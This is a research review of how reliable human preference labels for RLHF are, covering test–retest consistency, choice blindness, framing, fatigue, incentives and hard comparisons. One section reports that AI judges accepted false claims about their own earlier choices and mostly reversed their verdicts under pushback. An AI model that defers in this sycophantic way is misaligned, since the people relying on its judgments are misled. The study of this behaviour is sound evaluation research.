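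Only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt, so this isn't a test–retest rate. In the other pairs, the participant had scored different responses, which may have deserved different scores. A wider search in the paper's appendix has the same problem. About 55% of its pairs had inconsistent scores, and the rate hardly changed as the required similarity between prompts rose from 0.6 to 1. If changes in wording had caused the inconsistency, the rate should have fallen. Differences between the responses are a likelier cause, since PRISM showed participants up to four responses to each opening prompt to score separately.

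The strictest test used the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were all identical. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. In a case the researchers called an artifact, a participant gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

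The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The categories also depend on judgments about what someone could plausibly care about. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores.

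Some of these cases may not be repeats over time either. After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model to each message, and for a simple message the two could be identical. One participant gave 100 and 50 to identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." The replies mention investing, and few people would have that exchange twice, so the participant may well have seen both copies on the same screen. The scoring would still be odd, but it would not be evidence about whether the participant's opinion lasted.

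### Rewording the same request

In *PluriHarms* (2026), the other dataset in the analysis, 100 annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings, this time requiring a similarity of only 0.7. They found seven pairs of prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of these (35.7%), the annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

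Four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked about teenagers. The researchers considered the other three pairs equivalent, so those are a better test of consistency. For these, 71% of annotators rated the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other, and 17% rated them more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels and suppress automatic shutdown.

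Even the prompts paired as equivalent may not be fully equivalent. Annotators as a group found the first reactor prompt more harmful than the second, with average ratings of 80 and 65. By contrast, two questions about Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2, and only 5% of annotators gave them ratings more than 30 points apart.

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each annotator, the researchers calculated the variance of the ratings for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided it by the variance they would expect in a random set of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme barely helps predict how the annotator will rate a prompt. The researchers then simulated votes by panels of five drawn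 from all annotators, from the half with lower ratios, or from the half with higher ratios.

Annotators with lower ratios, who count as more consistent, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, so collecting more labels won't average it out. But the ratio doesn't compare answers to repeated questions, and it can make careful judgment look inconsistent. If one annotator rates every prompt about self-injury at 90 and another gives low ratings to those that ask how to prevent it, the first will look more consistent and also harsher, although the second is making a sensible distinction. In the appendix, panels from the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts and panels from the inconsistent half flipped 11, so changing the panel in either direction alters some results.

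The researchers didn't train a reward model in either analysis, and they leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve one. They found that demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer couldn't avoid inconsistent annotators by recruiting based on these traits.

Results for ratings may also overstate how inconsistent annotators are when they compare responses. Someone who scores two responses 60 and 70 one day and 80 and 90 the next has changed both ratings but still prefers the same response. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality using both comparisons and ratings. The correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's was 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. One annotator gave the lowest or highest possible score 10% of the time, and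 another 81% of the time. Comparisons largely avoid this difference in how annotators use the scale.

### When an unsteady preference is still useful

An annotator who sometimes contradicts themselves can still supply useful labels. The Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as probabilistic, so it allows for some inconsistency. If someone chooses response A 75% of the time, the model represents this as a reward gap of 1.1. Two independent answers from that person will match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though the preference is real and stable. The model predicts lower agreement for smaller gaps, which matches the lower agreement on "slightly better" pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

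Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when the annotator weighs legitimate considerations differently from one occasion to the next. In that case, a choice made 75% of the time reflects a weak preference, and training on it is reasonable. They don't accept the argument for answers that reflect no preference or for answers that shift systematically with wording or presentation.

Systematic shifts in annotators' answers are a more serious problem than random inconsistency. If annotators choose at random when they have no preference, their labels favour each response equally often and pull the reward gap towards zero, which is the right value for that pair. These labels waste money and add noise, but they don't teach the reward model anything false. If the wording of the question biases every annotator towards shorter answers, collecting more labels repeats the bias, and the reward model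 learns it as if it were a real preference.

Test–retest agreement doesn't show which of these situations a developer is in. The 68% figure would arise if annotators chose their usual answer 80% of the time on every pair, but also if they always gave the same answer on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. In the first case every label carries some information, while in the second most carry none. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't help, because both cases predict three matching answers on 52% of pairs. Showing each pair four times could distinguish them in a large enough sample, because an even split would occur on 15% of pairs in the first case and 24% in the second.

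For a simpler check, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 labels adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would measure overall test–retest agreement to within about 4 percentage points. With 20 repeats, one annotator's agreement can be measured only to within about 20 points, which is too imprecise to rank people reliably.

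*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset of judgments about what robots should do, has every participant answer the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice and weights each participant's answers by how well the two sets match. This reduces the influence of careless people without penalizing unusual tastes. It doesn't catch a participant who misunderstands the question the same way both times.

### Choices that researchers secretly swapped

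In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone reversed their choice. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and they usually explained why they had picked it. Psychologists call this "choice blindness".

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response labeled as their choice and were asked to explain in writing why they had picked it. Four of these ten times, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people never did.

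The reasons they wrote are more informative than the 91%:

| What the written reason described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |
| The response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| The response they had rejected | 21.0% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though the page showed them the other response. They seem to have remembered what they liked without realizing, or without mentioning, that the text in front of them was different. The failure was clearest in the 21% of cases where people praised a response they had just rejected. One participant chose an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. AI models sorted the reasons into these categories, with manual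 checks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The page showed a single response with no letter to identify it, so participants with a vague suspicion couldn't check it against the other response and had little reason to complain. In a final questionnaire, some participants who had reported no swaps described the manipulation correctly. Ordinary labelling tools often keep both responses on screen and don't ask for reasons, so people might notice more or fewer swaps there.

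The swap happened after the participant had chosen, so the experiment shows that people rarely catch a reversed record of their choice, but not that the choice was arbitrary or that they would choose differently next time. Wu lists test–retest stability as future work. The 91% therefore doesn't estimate how many stored labels are wrong, though it helps motivate the paper's other experiments, which flip labels, train reward models on them, and use those models for best-of-N selection. For developers, the experiment implies that annotators are unlikely to notice if a software bug reverses their labels, and that a plausible written reason is poor evidence that a label is correct.

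### AI judges under the same test

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges, all models from 2024 or 2025. Each judge chose between two responses and explained its choice. Wu then calmly thanked it for choosing the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges went along with the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time.

Much of this apparent reliability came from having the judge's earlier explanation in view. When the first answer was only a letter, four of the fifteen judges accepted the false claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. The median judge changed its answer 91% of the time when the message described its choice correctly but argued that the other response was much better.

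These results matter more for developers who have AI judges discuss their verdicts or reconsider them after feedback than for those who ask a judge once and store the answer. A judge can give the same answer every time it sees the same input and still base that answer on something irrelevant, so a better test for ordinary labelling is to change the order of the responses. GPT-4o was very consistent when it sorted the news articles twice, with an alpha of 0.93. But when Kirk and colleagues had it play the part of their participants, talk to the four chatbots and rank the conversations, it put the first one listed on top 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time. Human participants put the first one on top 24% of the time and the last one 29% of the time.

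### How wording and training change the answers

If annotators construct some of their preferences while labelling, the developer's instructions help determine those preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to use this effect deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared a vehicle's short paths across a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

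Two sensible ways to compare such paths are by the points collected so far, called partial return, and by how far each path departs from the best possible moves, called regret. A path that picks up coins may have more points even though the other path is a better way to reach the destination. An algorithm that assumes people used one rule will misinterpret choices they made by the other.

The researchers taught everyone the scoring system and then tried three ways of steering their choices:

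1. They displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling participants to use it. With about 40 people per group, both numbers shifted choices towards the matching rule.
2. They trained participants to calculate one of the two quantities and use it. With ten people per group, both kinds of training worked. When participants then moved to an unfamiliar game, only the partial-return training still had a significant effect, perhaps because regret takes more effort to work out.
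3. They changed only the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path the participant preferred, produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking which showed "better decision-making" had no significant effect on how well choices matched regret. Each group had nine people.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was towards regret, which wasn't the rule the researchers wanted.

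These were paths on a grid with known scores, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to chatbot responses. But chatbot comparisons have the same ambiguity, since an annotator comparing two replies mid-conversation could judge which is more satisfying now or which is more likely to solve the user's problem in the end. Training annotators to apply one standard should make their labels more consistent, but the standard still has to suit the purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that participants trained on partial return followed the rule closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving than those learned from untrained participants' choices. The researchers attribute this to the rule, because many reward functions can fit choices based on partial return.

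## Fatigue and working conditions

An annotator who reads both responses carefully in the first hour of a shift may skim by the sixth. Researchers have rarely measured this decline for preference pairs, because few datasets record when each label was made or how long the annotator had been working. Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from other labelling tasks, where the items are often shorter and the work is faster.

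### Timing data from preference studies

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) provides some of the best direct evidence on fatigue. In the study, 94 people each scored 20 pairs of chatbot responses in shuffled order. Half of the participants read the responses and half heard them as audio. Participants sped up during the session, but their average scores didn't drift. The researchers attribute the speed-up to efficiency rather than declining effort. A stable average can't establish this, because bored participants who moved the slider at random around its usual position would also produce one. The sessions were also short, with readers spending 79 seconds on each pair and finishing in under half an hour.

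In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each annotator compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and the researchers plotted the time spent on each pair to look for fatigue. Annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest annotator was a professional reader whose pace stayed steady. The researchers kept this person's labels after checking that removing them changed the results by less than 2 percentage points. The steady pace shows that the annotator didn't rush toward the end, but their attention could still have declined gradually.

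Other studies provide even less evidence about fatigue. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) had ten volunteers compare 24 pairs of charts and measured their fatigue with a questionnaire afterwards. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour among five annotators making binary choices, but never defines the measure, which could be accuracy, agreement or something else.

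Limits on session length also depend on the task. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds on average. At that speed, 50 pairs would take nearly six hours, compared with just over one hour for Broukhim and colleagues' readers.

### Fatigue and learning in other tasks

Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026), in *WarBias*, report how labels changed with position in a session. Their annotators reviewed sets of three Ukrainian sentences for a benchmark of stereotypes, accepting or rejecting each set. The second round of reviews, with 34 annotators, gave these results:

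| Position in session | Reviews | Rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 243 | 31.3% | 44.0 s |
| 6–10 | 155 | 24.5% | 28.2 s |
| 11–20 | 202 | 28.7% | 28.3 s |
| 21–50 | 188 | 9.6% | 19.9 s |
| 51 or later | 145 | 6.9% | 17.4 s |

The drop in rejections looks like fatigue, since accepting a set took one swipe and rejecting it also meant giving a reason. Part of the drop occurred because the annotators who worked longest were more lenient throughout. But all six annotators with at least 40 reviews also rejected fewer sets after their twentieth review than before it. Another possible cause is that the later sets were better, because the software showed disputed and previously flagged sets first.

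*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by a form of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students, and the researchers interpret it as a sign of "autopilot" labelling.

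A change in the mix of tweets, or in where the students drew the line between neutral and negative, could also lengthen the runs, even if the students considered every tweet carefully. The final dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and labels with those shares in random order would have an average run length of 1.6. For a batch that was 60% neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive, the average would be 1.9.

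Speed didn't explain the falling agreement either. The biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement was stable, and the sharpest fall in agreement came after speed had levelled off. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the students' labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches were more spread out in time and overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation, so the effects of fatigue, schedules and changing standards are hard to separate. Students who worked at the same time may also have discussed the tweets, although the software hid their labels from each other.

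Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, state that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but they report no measurement of it. Their ten participants labelled chatbot conversations in two 25-minute blocks, and all of them completed more labels in the second block, which suggests learning.

Fatigue can be hard to detect because annotators also learn as they work, so their accuracy may rise early in a session and fall later. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite three studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. In their own analysis of tweets labelled by 44 students, they dropped the later labels of the students who had labelled the most tweets, to limit the effect of fatigue.

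Tasks with known answers can reveal both improvement and decline in a worker's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines individual records from a project in which 2,571 crowdworkers classified photographs. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these workers because their accuracy changed clearly, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

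### Order effects

The order in which annotators see items can also affect their labels, even before they get tired. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three datasets that the previous item influenced the next label. For instance, after several "yes" answers, an annotator may feel that a "no" is due. If all annotators see the items in the same order, they may all make the same mistake. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator makes these errors more likely to cancel out. Developers should also shuffle the two responses within each pair, since participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study tended to score the second response slightly higher.

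Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested order effects by randomly assigning 917 annotators to five versions of a task. In one version, annotators checked up to 50 tweets for offensive language and then checked the same tweets for hate speech. Another version reversed the order. Annotators called 59.0% of tweets offensive when they checked for offensive language first and 54.4% when they checked for it second. In two other versions, annotators answered both questions about each tweet before moving to the next, and the order of the questions barely affected the share called offensive (58.5% and 58.8%).

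Fatigue could explain this, because annotators working in separate blocks answer only one of the questions while tired, whereas alternating spreads the fatigue over both. Kern and colleagues offer fatigue only as a possible explanation. Contrast is another, since ordinary rudeness may seem mild after annotators have looked for hate speech in 50 tweets. Classifiers trained on labels from the two block orders still had almost the same accuracy at detecting offensive language, 79.4% and 79.7%, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets.

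### When tired labels cancel out

The harm from fatigue depends on whether tired annotators make random errors or lean in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, express this by averaging preferences over the annotators' states:

recorded P(A over B) = Σₛ w(s) · P(A over B in state s)

Here w(s) is the share of labels annotators give in state s, such as rested or tired. Suppose tired annotators give 20% of labels. The table shows three possibilities, with the reward gap a Bradley–Terry model would learn from each recorded share.

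| What tired annotators do | Rested annotators choosing A | Tired annotators choosing A | Recorded share for A | Reward gap without and with fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 80% | 50% | 74% | 1.39 → 1.05 |
| Lean towards A | 50% | 65% | 53% | 0 → 0.12 |
| Lean towards B | 55% | 25% | 49% | 0.20 → −0.04 |

Guessing shrinks the reward gap but leaves A ahead. A bias that annotators share, such as one caused by the wording of the question, doesn't average out, and in the last row it reverses the ranking. This can happen even if the annotators don't influence one another, as long as they lean the same way often enough.

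A small leaning in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. The second row is Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example. If the drift penalty β is 0.1, an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

Shared working conditions can also make the data less informative than their size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200 and give one label each, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group. Those labels carry as much information as 48 independent ones, which widens the margin of error on an even split from about 3 percentage points to 14. The correlation is an assumption, as nobody has measured it among preference annotators.

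### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained strain may give annotators a shared preference for responses that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference task, or from safety labelling that the same workers do at other times. A reward model trained on their choices might then favour emotional validation more than rested annotators would.

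Psychological strain may push different annotators' labels in the same direction, but there is no direct evidence of this from preference labelling. The evidence for strain itself comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said hate-speech labelling was so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes. Another said their mood could determine whether they called a borderline tweet hate speech. These accounts make a shared bias plausible but don't demonstrate it.

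Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe how a developer could test the hypothesis. The developer could use timestamps to measure session length and the gaps between judgments, and use the prompts to determine how much distressing material an annotator had recently seen. If the hypothesis is right, the preference for validating responses should grow with exposure, most strongly on prompts about distress. Choices that stayed stable after accounting for topic, changes of model and new instructions would weaken the hypothesis. A chatbot's warmth alone would be weak evidence for it, since the developer may have intended the chatbot to be warm.

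### Pay and low effort

Annotators may also work carelessly because their pay rewards speed. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) paid workers $0.25 for each comparison of two summaries. A worker who took 79 seconds per comparison would earn about $11 an hour, and one who took half as long would earn about $23. Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour. Paying for time worked removes the reward for rushing but doesn't reward careful reading. Neither study varied the pay, so neither shows which method produces better labels.

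Incentives can favour quantity. Makovska and colleagues' leaderboard ranked annotators by the number of sets they reviewed multiplied by their accuracy on sets with planted errors, so someone who reviewed 200 sets at 60% accuracy would rank above someone who reviewed 100 at 90%.

Some low-effort work is easy to detect. Broukhim and colleagues began each session by asking participants to choose between a sensible response and a nonsensical one, and 12 of 106 chose the nonsensical one. Guessers would pass half the time, so if guessing caused every failure, about 23% of participants guessed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

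*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus for careful work. In one version of its model, an annotator judges some pairs properly and guesses at random on the rest. The company can't see which pairs were guessed, so it mixes in pairs with known answers, called golden questions, and pays a bonus to annotators who do well on them. If careful annotators get 95% of golden questions right and the bonus requires at least nine correct answers out of ten, a careful annotator would earn it 91% of the time, while someone who guessed on half of the pairs would earn it 19% of the time.

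Golden questions need nearly certain answers, and they should look like ordinary pairs so that annotators can't spot them and try hard only on those. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with paid annotators, golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than checks in which annotators are told which answer to give. Adding more questions helps only slowly. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, so going from 10 to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 4.5.

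Annotators who make little effort can skim responses rather than guess. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to study how people read preference pairs and found that they tended to skip the later part of responses. Reading less was not associated with more disagreement. Annotators who judge mainly by the opening may agree with each other and still miss an error near the end. Their labels could then share a bias that neither agreement nor an easy golden question would reveal.

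### An audit for fatigue

To detect fatigue, a developer should first shuffle the pairs separately for each annotator, so that later pairs are no harder on average. Five kinds of record would then help to distinguish fatigue from learning and lasting changes in judgment:

1. **Pairs with known answers.** These should appear throughout the session. Accuracy that rises early suggests learning, and accuracy that falls later suggests fatigue. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 answers from early in sessions and 200 from late, pooled across annotators.
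2. **Repeated pairs.** The software should repeat pairs at random positions without marking them. If pairs repeated late in a session get matching answers less often than pairs repeated early on, annotators have become less consistent. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) used a similar design, in which one annotator worked for six hours and saw 20 of 100 clips again, at least 20 positions later. Twenty repeats are too few to compare early and late work.
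3. **Time per pair.** The developer should adjust this for the length of the responses. A speed-up is worrying if accuracy or consistency falls with it, but practice also makes people faster.
4. **Runs of the same choice.** If the software randomly places responses on the left or right, choices of side should behave like coin tosses, with an average run of two. In 100 pairs, a run of 12 or more has only about a 2% chance of occurring. This won't catch someone who always picks the longer response, which needs a separate check.
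5. **Breaks.** The software should log every break and schedule some at random times. If accuracy recovers after a scheduled break, fatigue is a likely cause. Voluntary breaks are harder to interpret, because tired people are more likely to take them.

Even in a small project, such records can distinguish fatigue from a lasting change in an annotator's standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked uses of a rhetorical device in research papers as annoying or not. One annotator's rate on items from 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, done on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator's standard had probably changed between the two. Reviewing a shared set of examples before each batch might correct that, but rest breaks wouldn't.

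## Comparisons that are hard to judge

Some pairs are hard to judge because the two responses are about equally good. Others are hard because one response is much worse but its flaw is easy to miss, such as a wrong date in a fluent biography or a bug in tidy code. Annotators may split evenly on both kinds of pair, but their choice matters much more for the second kind.

### Close differences and hidden ones

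Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes both cases with one formula:

log-odds of choosing A = default tendency + attention × true difference

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are the reward gap. The true difference is the reward gap annotators would perceive if they took in everything relevant. Attention is 0 when they can't see that difference at all and 1 when the Bradley–Terry formula holds. It works like the rationality coefficient but can vary from pair to pair. The default tendency covers anything else that makes annotators favour one response, such as its position or format.

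Very different situations can produce the same choices:

| Situation | Default tendency | Attention | True difference | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| A is much better, but nobody can tell | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| A is better, but B looks more polished | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |

A reward model would learn a gap of zero in all three rows, which is right only in the first. More labels would only make the 50% estimate more precise. The problem is general. Xing proves that any rewards proposed for a set of responses can fit the observed choices perfectly under some combination of default tendencies. A larger reward model or dataset can't fix this without outside information about attention or default tendencies.

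Uneven attention can also put responses in the wrong order even when most annotators prefer the better response in every pair. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose B over C 88% of the time because B's advantage is obvious, but they choose A over B or C only 60% of the time because A's advantages are subtle. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A because of its large margin over C. Xing also derives a test for circular preferences from this kind of mismatch.

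### How many labels a hidden difference needs

Suppose a developer knows that the true difference between two responses has size d but not which response is better. The developer accepts a probability α of getting the answer wrong. If there is no default tendency, Xing proves that the number of independent labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (attention × d)²

With a difference of 1 and an allowed error of 5%, the numerator is 3.24, so the developer needs at least 3.24 labels when attention is 1 and at least 81 when it is 0.2. A slightly tighter bound gives 3.5 and 81.3.

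No method can work with fewer labels than these minimums, and real requirements are higher. A majority vote would need 11 labels at attention 1 and about 270 at attention 0.2. In both calculations, cutting attention to a fifth multiplies the number of labels by about 25.

This favours paying for better judgments over paying for more of them. If doubling the time per pair doubled annotators' attention, a quarter as many labels would be enough, and the job would take half as many hours. Xing leaves it to future work to measure how much attention improves with more time, better information or AI assistance.

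### Training on easy pairs and hard ones

Researchers disagree about what makes a pair hard, which makes it more difficult to tell whether hard pairs help or harm training. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) define hard pairs as those with small reward gaps. They argue that a single label misrepresents a close pair, because the label is the same whether 55% or 95% of people would agree with it. Estimating that percentage to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels for an evenly split pair and 35 for one that splits 90–10.

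To test this, they trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score the same pairs, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained policies with each reward model. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the ones annotators had chosen in the test set, and the table shows how often it preferred the policy's:

| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest gaps | Share kept by gap |
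|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat. But pairs with large gaps beat a random subset at nearly every size. The same approach raised the win rate of a DPO policy from 66.8% to 73.6%.

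The reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed. Lin and colleagues report that "calibrated accuracy" improved, but this metric is the average probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. A model can usually raise it by scaling up all its rewards, so the improvement isn't good evidence of better calibration.

Pairs with small gaps also seem more likely to have wrong labels. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but with less than 50% in the fifth with the smallest gaps, where its answers were also less consistent. Removing the small-gap pairs may have helped because they were close, because their labels were wrong, or both.

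In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a pair's difficulty by how badly models trained on other pairs predicted its label. They split the data in half at random, trained a DPO model on each half and calculated its loss on every pair in the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. The order in which models learned the pairs was similar across model families and training subsets, which suggests that difficulty is partly a property of the pair.

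They then trained on only the easier half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. The method favours longer responses, but after a correction for length the gains were still 12 and 7 percentage points. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easiest to hardest, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

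Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and aren't necessarily mislabelled. As evidence, they report that flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset didn't restore performance. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but many could still have been. If 40% of the flipped labels had been wrong, flipping would have corrected those but made the other 60% wrong.

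Their measure of difficulty also makes the result harder to interpret. The loss is 0.69 when a model scores both responses equally, and higher only when it scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The pairs with the highest losses are therefore ones where models trained on other data disagree with the label. The annotator may have made a mistake or had unusual taste, but may also have noticed a difference that the models missed, in which case the discarded label was especially valuable.

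Responses can also differ greatly in wording without differing in quality. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested whether reward models learn more from pairs of dissimilar responses, meaning pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.8. Training on these pairs often made a model with 350 million parameters more accurate than training on a random sample of the same size, but it made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

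### The case for labelling uncertain pairs

Favouring easy pairs seems to contradict the standard idea in active learning that people should label the examples the model is least sure about. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, one label gives p(1 − p) units of information about the reward gap, where p is the chance of choosing A. This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split, so labels on evenly split pairs look almost three times as useful.

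Xing's model multiplies the information in a label by the square of the annotator's attention. At attention 0.2, a label on an evenly split pair carries 0.01 units of information, one ninth as much as a label on a 90–10 pair at full attention. Choosing uncertain pairs is therefore efficient only if annotators can see the differences between the responses.

A reward model may also be uncertain about a pair because it has seen few similar examples. People might find the pair easy to judge, and their labels would teach the model something new. Active learning should work best on pairs that are hard for the model but easy for annotators. A predicted probability near 50% isn't enough to distinguish these from pairs that annotators also find hard.

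Label quality affects whether hard pairs are worth keeping. Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than in a cleaner dataset. When each pair has one unreliable label, discarding the hardest pairs may remove more error than information. If each pair has several careful labels, a reward model could learn distinctions from the hard pairs that it can't learn from obvious ones.

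Larger models also seem to benefit from training on more of the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on varying shares of the data, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. The best share rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. They caution that they designed and tested the approach only for DPO. The largest model they tested was also fairly small, so it is unclear whether a much larger one should train on all the pairs.

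### Recording how strong a preference is

Instead of inferring strength from a model, developers can ask annotators for it, with options such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three common ways of using these grades in training:

- A margin loss subtracts a fixed number from the reward gap before calculating the loss, so the gap has to be larger for strong preferences. Meta's Llama 2 team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
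- A scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a number. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 team used 3, 2 and 1.
- A soft label replaces certainty with a probability, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 75% for "slightly better".

These choices change training considerably. If the reward gap is currently 1, the gradient pushes it upwards with this force:

| Loss | "Significantly better" | "Slightly better" |
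|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled by 3 or 1 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft label of 95% or 75% | 0.22 | 0.02 |

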